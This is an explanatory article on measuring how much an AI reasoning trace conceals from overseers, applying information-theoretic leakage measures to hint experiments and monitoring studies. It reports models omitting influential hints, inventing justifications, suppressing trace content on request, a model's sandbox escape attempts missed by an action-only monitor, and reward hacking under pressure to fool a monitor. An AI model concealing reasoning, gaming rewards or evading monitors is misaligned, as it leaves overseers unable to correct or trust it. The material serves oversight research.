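# Measuring what a reasoning trace conceals: mutual information, min-entropy leakage and gain-function leakage

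## What it means for a reasoning trace to conceal something

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps is the model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought. Writing out the steps helps the model with harder problems, and it also helps overseers, who read the trace to learn why the model acted as it did. An overseer may be a developer, an outside evaluator, or another AI model that a developer has set to watch the first one, and can check the trace for signs of cheating, confusion or bad intent.

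A reasoning trace may leave out what the overseer is looking for. For example, a model may take its answer from a leaked answer key and then write several paragraphs of ordinary-looking algebra without mentioning the key. Researchers have good evidence that such omissions happen, but no settled way to measure their size. Information theory and computer security offer three main candidates. Roughly, Shannon mutual information measures how much uncertainty reading the trace removes, min-entropy leakage measures how much it improves the reader's single best guess, and gain-function leakage measures how much it improves the reader's decisions. The choice of measure can change which of two models counts as concealing more.

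### Why overseers read traces

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) argued that systems that reason in human language offer an unusual opportunity, because overseers can check the text for an intent to misbehave. They added that this method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* gives examples of how reading traces has been useful. Readers have caught reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a training task by exploiting a flaw in the grading, and have learned whether a model has detected that it is being evaluated, which its outward behaviour may not reveal.

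The reasoning trace is one of several sources an overseer can use. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which lists four: the model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world, and its messages to other AI systems. AISI interviewed 25 experts for the study and concluded that current oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems but depend on conditions that are likely to weaken.

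### The hint experiments of 2025

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether traces disclose an influence that the experimenters planted. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to one of the options. Once they had established that the model used the hint, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. Some hints were mild, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or made-up metadata that contained the answer. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, stated the answer, and let the model decide whether to use it.

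The average rate of mention over all the kinds of hint was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. On prompts with the "unauthorized access" hint, Claude mentioned it more often than R1 (41% versus 19%). Traces that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Anthropic also tried to raise these rates by training Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its trace would put more into it. Disclosure rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often invented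 a justification for the wrong answer.

Anthropic acknowledged that quizzes with planted hints are contrived, that its study covered models from only two developers, and that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without their traces. The percentages also depend on the details of the test. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same six categories of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates of mention between 39.7% and 89.9%. R1's rate was 74.8%, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. Young suggests more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment as reasons for the gap. The choice of judge clearly affects the rate, since two automatic classifiers gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6% on the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer.

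It seems fair to treat the 2025 percentages as specific to two models, one set of hints and one judge. The qualitative finding has held up better. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the traces with the final answers that users see. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a misleading hint, the trace contained words related to the hint and the answer contained none. In 11.8%, neither text acknowledged the hint. In this kind of test, reading the trace therefore recovers most but not all of what the answer leaves out.

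### The picture at the end of 2026

Newer models are more able to leave things out of their reasoning traces. AISI published test results on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

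According to a Chinese news account of the work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working. The best of the previously tested models had reached problems worth about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, but the increase matters for concealment because a model does not need to write down steps that it can carry out silently. The researchers also told models to keep specified content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI limited that finding to tests with explicit instructions and gave no rate for ordinary use, so the tests give little evidence of how often models withhold content unprompted.

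OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the same two abilities, reasoning without a trace and controlling what goes into one. Base models that predicted text more accurately reasoned better without a trace, and reinforcement learning could increase models' control over a trace's content. OpenAI regards both abilities as imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale.

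Watching only a model's actions is not an obvious substitute for reading its reasoning trace. According to 凤凰网科技, a monitor that saw only actions missed 45% of the escape attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a sealed environment meant to restrict what a model can reach. For earlier models, the share was under 15%. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

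### Omission and unfaithfulness

Researchers call a trace faithful when it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. Hint experiments use a narrower test, in which a trace is unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the trace does not mention the hint. Barez, Wu, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that traces often diverge from the model's real decision process and that many researchers, including those working on medical AI, are too quick to treat them as explanations.

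Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that omitting the hint does not by itself make a trace unfaithful. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, spreads its computation over many components working at once. Describing that computation in prose means leaving things out, so a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be an incomplete but accurate summary of the real reasoning.

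To test this, they asked whether the hint would surface if the model had more chances to mention it. For each question they drew 128 traces and kept the n traces whose answer had moved to the hinted option. If c of those mention the hint, the probability that a random selection of k of them includes at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The score then averages this over questions. With the professor hint, the small model gemma-3-4b-it climbed close to 0.9 at k = 16, while two Llama models rose more slowly and stayed below 0.5. When the hint took the form of metadata, or of black squares marking the suggested option, extra draws made little difference for any of the three. Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with k under all three hints on the one dataset reported, most of all under the professor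 hint.

Critics can object that the score cherry-picks, because it credits a model for its most revealing trace out of sixteen. Zaman and Srivastava answer that occasional, random mentions would produce rising curves for every type of hint. This is not fully convincing, because a mention rate close to zero also produces a nearly flat curve. The judge model is another weakness. Of the mentions it reported, 36% were real (its precision), and it found 31% of the real ones (its recall). Its false mentions also accumulate over repeated draws, as true ones do.

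The result is of limited practical use to an overseer, because the trace that matters is usually the one that accompanied the action under review. If every trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, faithful@16, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentions it, would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 0.89. An overseer reading one trace would still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. The objection may well be right about why the hint is missing, but the overseer still lacks that information.

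A second argument in the same paper is more favorable to the overseer. Models received the original prompt, without the hint, together with a trace written under the hint's influence that never mentioned it. The probability of the hinted answer changed, and for the professor hint it rose in every model and task initially tested. The trace therefore carried some information about the hint, which a good enough reader might detect.

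METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that a second model can often detect when a model has used a clue, even if the reasoning trace does not acknowledge it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answer. The second model saw the problem, the trace and the output, but neither the clue nor the original prompt, and judged whether the first model had used a clue. It recognised 99.3% of the runs that used one and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. The detection rate stayed at about 99% even for trivial clues, which the traces often did not acknowledge. Part of this success probably comes from the set-up, because a correct answer at the end of a failed derivation looks suspicious.

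METR also tested clues so complex that a model could not decipher them without its trace. Among 21,272 such runs, it found only three in which the model plausibly showed neither its steps nor the fact that it had a clue. This is strong evidence that necessary reasoning tends to appear in the trace, at least for 2025 models. That protection applies to fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing.

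Both results suggest defining disclosure by how much the overseer can learn about the hidden fact from the text, whether or not the text states it.

### Notation and a worked example

The prompt X is everything the model receives. The hidden state S is a fact about what drove the model's decision, such as whether it used a leaked answer key. "Hidden state" here does not mean the network's internal activations. The trace is Z, and the action A is what the model then does, such as giving an answer or running a command.

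The observer, here the overseer, starts with a prior: a probability for each possible hidden state before reading the trace. An overseer who has already seen the prompt and the action should let the prior reflect them, so that the trace gets credit only for what it adds. The channel is a table of the probability of each trace given each hidden state. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) lays such tables out in the usual way, with a row for each hidden fact and a column for each possible output, so every row sums to 1. After reading a trace z, the overseer moves to a posterior by Bayes' rule:

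P(s | z) = P(s) × P(z | s) / P(z),

where P(z), the overall probability of seeing that trace, is the sum of P(s) × P(z | s) over all hidden states s.

Suppose that a model uses a leaked key in 20% of 1,000 runs. The trace mentions the key in 40% of those runs. It also mentions the key in 5% of the other runs, perhaps because the model noticed the file and then solved the problem unaided. These numbers are invented for illustration.

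| Hidden state S | Prior | Trace mentions the key | Trace does not mention the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used the key | 0.20 | 0.40 (80 runs) | 0.60 (120 runs) |
| Model did not use the key | 0.80 | 0.05 (40 runs) | 0.95 (760 runs) |

The four decimals under the two trace headings form the channel. A mention occurs in 120 runs, and the model used the key in 80 of them, so the posterior probability of key use after a mention is 80/120, or 67%. After a trace with no mention, it is 120/880, or about 14%, down from the overseer's prior of 20%. The absence of a mention is therefore evidence against key use, but far too weak to rule it out.

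A real channel has a column for every text the model might write, which is far too many to list. Sorting traces into "mentions the key" and "does not" merges those columns into two and discards information. METR's detector did well on traces with no acknowledgment because it could use differences that this sorting ignores.

### Leakage when the reader is the overseer

This vocabulary comes from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that studies how much a program's visible behaviour reveals about data it should protect. A typical worry is that the time a program takes to reject a password reveals something about the password. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) describes the secret as information that "must be protected from adversaries". The adversary knows the prior and usually the channel, sees the output and updates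 by Bayes' rule. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) defines leakage by comparing how open the secret is to exploitation before and after the adversary sees the output.

For a reasoning trace, the hidden state takes the place of the secret and the trace takes the place of the output. The reader is now an overseer rather than an attacker, and we want the overseer to infer the hidden state, though the model may act to prevent this. The formulas stay the same, but high leakage is now desirable.

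The reversal also changes which guarantees are useful. Someone protecting a password wants proof that a program leaks at most a certain amount, whereas an overseer wants to know that a trace leaks at least a certain amount.

The concealed remainder is what full knowledge of the hidden state would give the overseer minus what the trace gives (the leakage), in the units of whichever measure is in use. Suppose the overseer only wants to be right about whether the model used the key. Without reading the trace, the best policy in the example is to answer "no" every time, which is right in 800 of 1,000 runs. Answering "yes" when the trace mentions the key and "no" otherwise is right in 840. Full knowledge would be right in all 1,000, which is 200 more correct answers than not reading. The trace adds 40 of those, so the concealed remainder is 160. An overseer who wanted something other than correct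 answers would get a different remainder from the same table.

The remainder does not depend on the model's motives. If compression and deliberate evasion produce the same channel, the remainder is the same, because both leave the overseer equally ignorant. A trace that reveals nothing about the hidden state can still leave a remainder of zero if the overseer already knows that state from server logs.

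### Two senses of "decision-relevant"

Only some omitted facts are worth measuring. The natural choice is to measure those relevant to a decision, but people are likely to mean different things by this because two decisions are involved.

A fact is relevant to the model's decision if the model would have acted differently had the fact been different. Hint experiments test this directly. Young counted a hint as influential only if adding it changed the model's answer to the option the hint pointed to. A fact is relevant to the overseer's decision if learning it would change what the overseer does, for example by leading them to block an action, repeat a test or delay a release.

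Suppose a programming model has to choose between two equally good sorting routines and picks the one that appears first in the prompt. Reversing the order would have reversed the choice, so the order affected the outcome. The overseer would accept either routine and has no use for knowing that the order decided between them.

The opposite case arises in safety testing. A model recognises that a scenario offering it a bribe is a test, and it refuses the bribe, as it would have done without recognising the test. An overseer who planned to cite the refusal as evidence for releasing the model would still want to know that the model recognised the test, because a refusal in a recognised test is weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere. The overseer would then probably run a better-disguised version.

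Anthropic's overall disclosure rates count a professor's opinion and unauthorized access equally, provided that each changed the model's answer. By those rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed less than R1 (25% against 39%). An overseer who would ignore the professor's opinion but investigate the unauthorized access has more reason to look at the rates for the "unauthorized access" class, where Claude disclosed more (41% against 19%).

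## Shannon mutual information and the reader it assumes

Mutual information comes from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Engineers use it to calculate how much information a noisy line can carry, and researchers studying leaks in computer systems adopted it early on. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith (2009) argued that the emerging consensus on using it was mistaken.

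Shannon mutual information measures leakage as the average reduction, in bits, in the reader's uncertainty. Whether this reduction helps an overseer depends on what the overseer does after reading the trace.

### Entropy before and after reading

Entropy measures how uncertain the reader is about the hidden state before reading anything:

H(S) = the sum, over all hidden states s, of P(s) × log2(1 / P(s)).

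The quantity log2(1 / P(s)) is the surprise of learning that s is true. It is 0 bits for a certainty, 1 bit for a state with probability 1/2, and 2 bits for a state with probability 1/4. Entropy is the average surprise. In the leaked answer key example, the model used the key in 20% of runs. The surprise is 2.32 bits for learning that it used the key and 0.32 bits for learning that it did not. The average over all runs is 0.722 bits.

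Conditional entropy, written H(S|Z), is the average uncertainty left after reading the trace. The reader computes it by finding the entropy of the posterior for each possible trace, then averaging these entropies weighted by the probability of each trace.

| Trace | Share of runs | Posterior probability that the model used the key | Entropy of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the key | 12% | 67% | 0.918 bits |
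| Does not mention the key | 88% | 14% | 0.575 bits |

The average is 0.12 × 0.918 + 0.88 × 0.575, or 0.616 bits. Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z) = 0.722 − 0.616 = 0.106 bits.

In the table, a mention of the key raises the overseer's uncertainty from 0.722 to 0.918 bits, because 67% is closer to even odds than 20% is. Yet a mention is the most useful thing the overseer could find in the trace. Palamidessi (2014), in *Protection of Sensitive Information*, notes that a single observation may raise entropy, although observations cannot raise it on average. Mutual information therefore describes the channel as a whole, and the change in entropy after one trace is a poor guide to that trace's value.

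Knowing the hidden state would remove all 0.722 bits of uncertainty. The traces remove 0.106 bits and leave 0.616, which is H(S|Z). By this measure, the traces conceal 85% of the information about the hidden state. Counting correct answers in the same example gave 160 out of 200, or 80%, so the two approaches roughly agree here.

### Asking yes/no questions

Palamidessi argues that an entropy needs an operational interpretation, which specifies what the reader can do and how to score the reader's success. For Shannon entropy, the usual interpretation is a reader who keeps asking an always-truthful source whether the hidden state is in a given set, until only one state remains possible. The score is the average number of questions. *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (2018) likewise describes the attacker in Shannon leakage as one who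 can ask such questions after observing the system.

The best strategy is to split the remaining possibilities into two equally probable groups with each question. Palamidessi's example has eight states: two with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/8 and four with probability 1/16. This strategy identifies each of the two most likely states in two questions, each of the next two in three, and each of the last four in four. The average is 2.75 questions, which equals the entropy. If all eight states were equally likely, each would take three questions.

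For an overseer, a question could be a follow-up check, such as searching a log or repeating a run without the key. H(S|Z) is then the average number of checks the overseer still needs after reading the trace, and mutual information is how much reading the trace reduces that average.

The match is exact only when the groups split evenly, which is impossible with two states of unequal probability. For a single run, an overseer can always settle whether the model used the key with one question, whatever the trace says, so the figures of 0.722 and 0.616 are more precise than a single run justifies. They become more accurate when the overseer investigates runs in batches. Before reading any traces, an overseer who asks the best questions about two independent runs at a time (starting with "were both clean?") needs an average of 0.78 questions per run. With three runs at a time, the average falls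 to 0.73, close to the entropy of 0.722.

### Stating probabilities and taking a logarithmic score

Mutual information measures the leakage from a single run exactly if the reader is a forecaster. This reader assigns a probability to every hidden state, then learns the true state and loses log2(1/q) points, where q is the probability it assigned to that state. As Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) explain in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, the best forecast is the reader's honest belief, which makes the average loss equal to the Shannon entropy. Shannon leakage is therefore a special case of gain-function leakage.

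Suppose the overseer has not read the trace and forecasts a 20% chance that the model used the key. The average loss is 0.722 points per run. Forecasting 10% while believing 20% would raise it to 0.786. With the trace, honest forecasts of 67% and 14% reduce the average loss by 0.106 points, from 0.722 to 0.616.

Few overseers are scored by this rule, although one who passes probability estimates to someone else for a decision is in a similar position. The rule also penalizes overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to the truth suffers an infinite loss, even if the error had no practical consequence.

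### Seeing many outputs

Mutual information was originally used to study repeated transmission. A channel's Shannon capacity is the largest mutual information it allows over all priors. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains that this is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit reliably, provided the sender can use the channel many times and choose a suitable code. A model writing a reasoning trace usually hasn't agreed on a code with its overseer, so this guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

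But a reader can accumulate evidence without a code if many outputs depend on one unchanging fact. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the probabilities of independent outputs under each hidden state, or equivalently adds their logarithms, so small differences that are useless in one output can become decisive over many.

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*. They put a four-digit PIN in the context of Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. They discarded any list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number differing from it in one digit. The observer used a copy of the model to calculate how probable the remaining lists would be under different candidate PINs.

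With one to three lists, the method recovered none of 12 trial PINs. With about 20 lists, it recovered 24 of 50 new PINs exactly, from 10,000 candidates each, and its top five guesses included the right PIN for 36 of the 50. In four cases the approximate search never reached the right PIN, so a reader that searched more thoroughly might do better.

A PIN chosen uniformly at random from 10,000 has 13.3 bits of entropy. Fano's inequality, which limits the uncertainty that can remain when a reader guesses correctly at a given rate, implies that a 48% success rate requires at least 5.4 bits of mutual information, or about 0.27 bits per list. A test that counted exact guesses from a single list would probably have missed this leak. In an easier test with four known PINs and a control without one, guesses of the condition from a single list were correct 77.2% of the time, against 20% by chance.

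The accumulated information cannot exceed the secret's entropy, so each new output about the same secret eventually adds less. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025) illustrates this with simulated readings of a secret that is either 1 or −1. Very noisy readings each add a small, almost constant amount at first, while with precise readings the first gives nearly all the information and the rest add almost nothing.

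Repeated outputs also don't help if they look the same under every hidden state. According to *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (2024), as the number of outputs grows, an observer's certainty about the secret approaches the limit the channel permits, which may be low. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked a model for numbers from 1 to 10, it gave nearly identical lists whatever the PIN, and detection fell to chance.

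The PIN attack also depended on having the right model. Scoring Qwen's lists with a different model worked much less well, and the full search recovered only one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. Developers overseeing their own models have the weights, but they would still need a hidden state that stays fixed from run to run, such as an instruction in the context or a goal acquired in training. Whether a model used a leaked key can differ from run to run, so reading the other 999 traces reveals little about a given run beyond improving the prior.

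### Rarity as the implicit stake

Entropy gives each hidden state a weight of P(s) × log2(1 / P(s)). A state can contribute at most this amount to mutual information, and it contributes the full amount when the trace always reveals it.

| Probability of the state | Surprise | Weight in the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.33 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.066 bits |
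| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.010 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 0.00002 bits |

Rarer states are more surprising, but each tenfold fall in probability adds only 3.3 bits of surprise, so the weight of a very rare state is close to zero.

Mutual information doesn't account for harm. Suppose two models each pick a variable name because of a stray comment in one run in 1,000, and switch off a logging tool to avoid detection in another one in 1,000. Model A's traces always reveal the first and never the second, while Model B's do the reverse and are otherwise the same. Both models have the same mutual information and the same concealed remainder, though almost any overseer would prefer Model B.

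The logarithmic score implies a stake of log2(1 / P(s)) for each state s, which is the penalty for forecasting the prior when s is true. An overseer's real stakes could match these penalties only by coincidence. The weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the states. If the analyst splits the one-in-1,000 logging case into 1,000 equally likely variants, say by the exact time of the switch-off, its total weight doubles from 0.010 to 0.020 bits, even though the case is no more harmful.

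### Smith's criticism

Smith judged a leakage measure by whether the number of bits it reports helps in calculating how much danger the leak creates. *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides from Aarhus University, turns this into two checks: the measure should be zero when nothing leaks, and larger values should correspond to larger threats.

Mutual information passes the first check because it is zero exactly when the output has the same probabilities whatever the secret is, so no reader can learn anything about the secret from it. Shannon defined perfect secrecy for encryption this way, as *On a Relationship between the Correct Probability of Estimation from Correlated Data* (2017) notes. Zero is equally unambiguous for an overseer trying to learn the secret, but it is the worst possible result.

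The second check fails if the danger is that an adversary will guess the secret in one try. Suppose a secret takes one particular value with probability 1/2, and otherwise takes one of 2^1000 other values, all equally likely. Each of the others has probability 2^−1001 and a surprise of 1,001 bits. The entropy is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1,001 = 501 bits.

A secret chosen uniformly from 2^501 values has the same entropy as the first secret, but nobody could realistically guess it. An adversary who guesses the first secret's most likely value is right half the time. Adding more unlikely values can raise the first secret's entropy without limit, while the chance of a correct guess stays at 1/2.

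Kelsey (2006), in *Entropy Definition*, made the same point on a cryptography mailing list with a distribution that has about 81 bits of entropy but would produce a guessable 80-bit key half the time. He considered Shannon entropy right for compression and channel capacity but wrong for measuring how hard a value is to guess. *Quantitative Information Flow*, by Gaboardi and Stoughton, gives a smaller example with ten possible values, where the chance of guessing correctly is 50%, although the distribution's 2.44 bits of entropy might suggest a chance of at most 2^−2.44, or 18%.

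Smith then compared two programs that handle a secret number whose possible values are all equally likely. For a 64-bit secret, his formulas give the following results.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The whole secret if it is divisible by 8, otherwise the number 1 | The last nine bits of the secret |
| Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Remaining entropy | 55.83 bits | 55 bits |
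| Chance of guessing the secret in one try after seeing the output | About 1 in 8 | 1 in 2^55, or about 1 in 36 quadrillion |

Mutual information ranks Program 2 as slightly leakier, but Program 1 reveals the entire secret an eighth of the time. Fano's inequality does not fix this. It implies, from the remaining entropy, that a single guess fails at least 86% of the time for Program 1 and at least 84% for Program 2. The first bound is close to the true failure rate of 87.5%, but the second, though correct, is nearly useless because a guess almost never succeeds for Program 2.

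Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, attributes the discrepancy to Shannon entropy describing the average case when security depends on the worst case. This is slightly imprecise, because the one-in-eight chance is also an average over outputs. Shannon entropy averages surprise, while the one-in-eight figure averages the chance of guessing correctly.

The criticism is decisive for a reader with one guess, but it does not show that the entropies are wrong. Suppose a reader must instead identify the secret by asking yes/no questions. This reader needs no questions if Program 1 prints the secret and about 64 if it prints 1. The average is about 56, compared with 55 for Program 2, so Program 2 is slightly more helpful to this reader.

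An overseer might face the same choice between two models. One model's traces reveal the hidden state fully in an eighth of runs and almost nothing about it in the rest, while the other's always give a partial hint. If the overseer can act only when the hidden state is clear, the first model is far easier to oversee, even though mutual information would be higher for the second.

### Symmetry, the chain rule and additivity

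Mutual information is symmetric, so I(S;Z) = I(Z;S). Reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the hidden state by as much as knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the trace. In the key example, the entropy of the trace categories is 0.529 bits, and knowing whether the model used the key reduces it to 0.423, which again gives 0.106 bits of mutual information. Researchers who plant the hidden state themselves can therefore calculate mutual information from how the traces vary, without calculating posteriors. Lecture slides from École Polytechnique note that min-entropy leakage lacks this symmetry.

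The chain rule divides the information in several outputs among them. For two outputs,

I(S; Z1, Z2) = I(S; Z1) + I(S; Z2 | Z1),

where the last term is what the second output adds for a reader who has seen the first. Suppose the model either relies on the key throughout a session or never does, and the overseer reads two independent traces from that session. With the probabilities used above, the first trace provides 0.106 bits and the second adds 0.086, for a total of 0.192. The same rule lets an analyst credit separate paragraphs of one trace, or subtract what the prompt and the action had already revealed, and the parts always sum to the whole.

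When each run has its own hidden state and the runs are independent, the amounts add. Over 1,000 runs, the traces in the key example provide 106 bits and leave 616 bits of uncertainty. An overseer who had to find out the truth about every run would need 1,000 questions if they asked about one run at a time. With the best possible batching, they would need about 722 without the traces and about 616 with them.

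## Mutual information applied to reasoning traces

To apply mutual information to a reasoning trace, a researcher has to choose what the trace should be informative about. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, measured the information that each step adds, to find where a model's reasoning goes wrong. Monitoring research in 2026 has mostly used two other quantities: how much a reader can learn about the model's output from the trace, and how much of the prompt's influence on the output is missing from the trace.

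### Disclosure and bypass

Let O be the model's output (earlier called the action A), and let Y be a property of that output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

Disclosure is the average fall in uncertainty about Y when a reader who knows the prompt X also reads the trace Z, or I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z). The uncertainty that remains, H(Y|X,Z), is the concealed part.

Bypass, I(X;O|Z) = H(O|Z) − H(O|X,Z), is the information the prompt X still provides about the output O once the trace Z is known. It measures concealment directly, but it counts any influence of the prompt that the trace does not account for.

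For an overseer who has seen the prompt and the output, H(S|X,O,Z) measures how much of the hidden state S the trace leaves concealed. Neither of the two quantities above quite measures this, and it can be large when the bypass is zero. Suppose a hint in the prompt points to option B or option D with equal probability, and the model always follows it. The trace contains plausible algebra, never mentions the hint, and ends by naming the option. The trace determines the output, so the prompt adds no information about it and the bypass is 0 bits. If the trace stopped before revealing the option, the bypass would be 1 bit, though the trace would still not mention the hint.

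Bypass can also be large when the omission is harmless. The model that picks the first-listed sorting routine has a bypass of 1 bit if its trace does not reveal the choice. Bypass does not count a goal the model acquired in training, because that goal is not part of the prompt.

### How much a trace can improve a monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, begin with a diagram of what depends on what:

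X → Z, (X, Z) → O, (X, O) → Y.

The model writes the trace after reading the prompt, then produces the output from both. Because the property Y depends only on the prompt and the output, a perfectly skilled reader who has seen the prompt and the output learns nothing more about Y from the trace. In this framework, a trace is useful because it gives advance warning, for example to stop an action before it happens, or because a monitor finds it easier to interpret than the output.

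The leaked answer key does not fit this diagram, because whether the model used the key is not a property of the output. An answer copied from the key can be identical to one the model worked out itself. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their diagram applies when the property belongs to the computation or to the model itself, as situational awareness does.

It matters whether the reader has already seen the output. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a monitor correctly separated the answers that a hint had changed from those it had not. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the test does not show that the trace contributed anything.

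Anwar and colleagues define the uplift δ as the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees the prompt and the trace, minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. They prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y;Z|X)),

with information in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). The proof has three steps. For any one trace, the probability of the best guess can rise by no more than the total change in the reader's probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits that change to the square root of twice the divergence between the reader's beliefs with and without the trace. The average divergence is I(Y;Z|X), and averaging before taking the square root can only raise the limit.

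The inequality holds for any variable, so we can apply it to whether the model used the leaked key. The traces in that example contain 0.106 bits, or 0.0735 nats, which gives a maximum uplift of 38 percentage points. The actual uplift is 4 points, from 80% to 84%. A small refinement of the first step halves the limit to 19 points, because the best guess can gain at most half of the total change. The bound is still loose, especially when the property is rare. Above 0.5 nats, the published version allows an uplift of 100 points and so rules out nothing. Its main use is to show that a trace with almost no information about Y cannot help much.

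Fano's inequality instead gives the minimum information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy. For a yes/no property at even odds, an ideal monitor needs at least 0.119 bits from the trace to be right 70% of the time, 0.531 bits for 90%, and 0.919 bits for 99%. The minimum rises nearly as much between 90% and 99% as between 70% and 90%.

### Information about the output may be the wrong information

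Overseers often do not know in advance which property they will care about. Anwar and colleagues therefore also consider I(O;Z|X), the information that the trace gives about the whole output. They split it in two:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

The final term is the information the trace gives about the output once the property Y is known. The equation follows from applying the chain rule to I(O,Y;Z|X) in two orders and assuming that the trace adds no information about Y once the output is known.

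Both terms on the right are at least zero. If the trace carries no information about the output, it carries none about any property of the output, so positive I(O;Z|X) is necessary for uplift. It is not sufficient, because all the information may be in the final term. Suppose a model writes one of four equally likely programs, one for each combination of cheating or not cheating and using a loop or recursion. A trace that reveals only "loop" or "recursion" carries 1 bit of information about the output and none about cheating. Even information about cheating may give no uplift if it never changes the monitor's best guess.

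By a similar bound, a reader who sees the trace but not the output loses at most √(2 × I(Y;O|X,Z)) in accuracy. When the output determines the property, this mutual information equals the concealed remainder H(Y|X,Z). In an example from Anwar and colleagues, the trace is incomplete rather than deceptive. It correctly describes a recursive algorithm, but the program crashes because of an implementation choice the model made after writing the trace.

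### Rewarding informative traces

I(O;Z|X) can be estimated without labels for bad outputs, so a developer can use it as a training reward. For each prompt, Anwar and colleagues sampled 16 traces with their outputs. They rewarded a trace if the model gave its output a higher probability after that trace than on average after the 16 traces. They also divided the estimate by the output's length, so the reported values cannot be used directly in the square-root bound.

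They tested the reward in three environments, each with a planted exploit:

- In a coding task based on the MBPP problem set, the model saw two tests and could pass by hard-coding their answers. A third, hidden test exposed this.
- In BigMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In Lean4, the model translated mathematical statements into a formal language. The reward required only that the result compile, so a trivial statement was enough.

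The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. In some runs they also earned a reward when a monitor that read the prompt and the trace judged that they were not cheating, which put pressure on them to fool the monitor. The last column below, calculated from the cheating rates, gives the score of a monitor that always answers "not cheating", assuming that outputs which fail even the flawed check count as honest.

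| Environment | Reward | Cheating rate | Correct solutions | Monitor accuracy | Always "not cheating" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task only | 96% | 3% | 92% | 4% |
| MBPP | Task + monitor | 72% | 25% | 28% | 28% |
| MBPP | Task + monitor + information | 12% | 71% | 89% | 88% |
| BigMath | Task only | 99% | 1% | 32% | 1% |
| BigMath | Task + monitor | 97% | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| BigMath | Task + monitor + information | 1% | 19% | 94% | 99% |
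| Lean4 | Task only | 85% | 14% | 16% | 15% |
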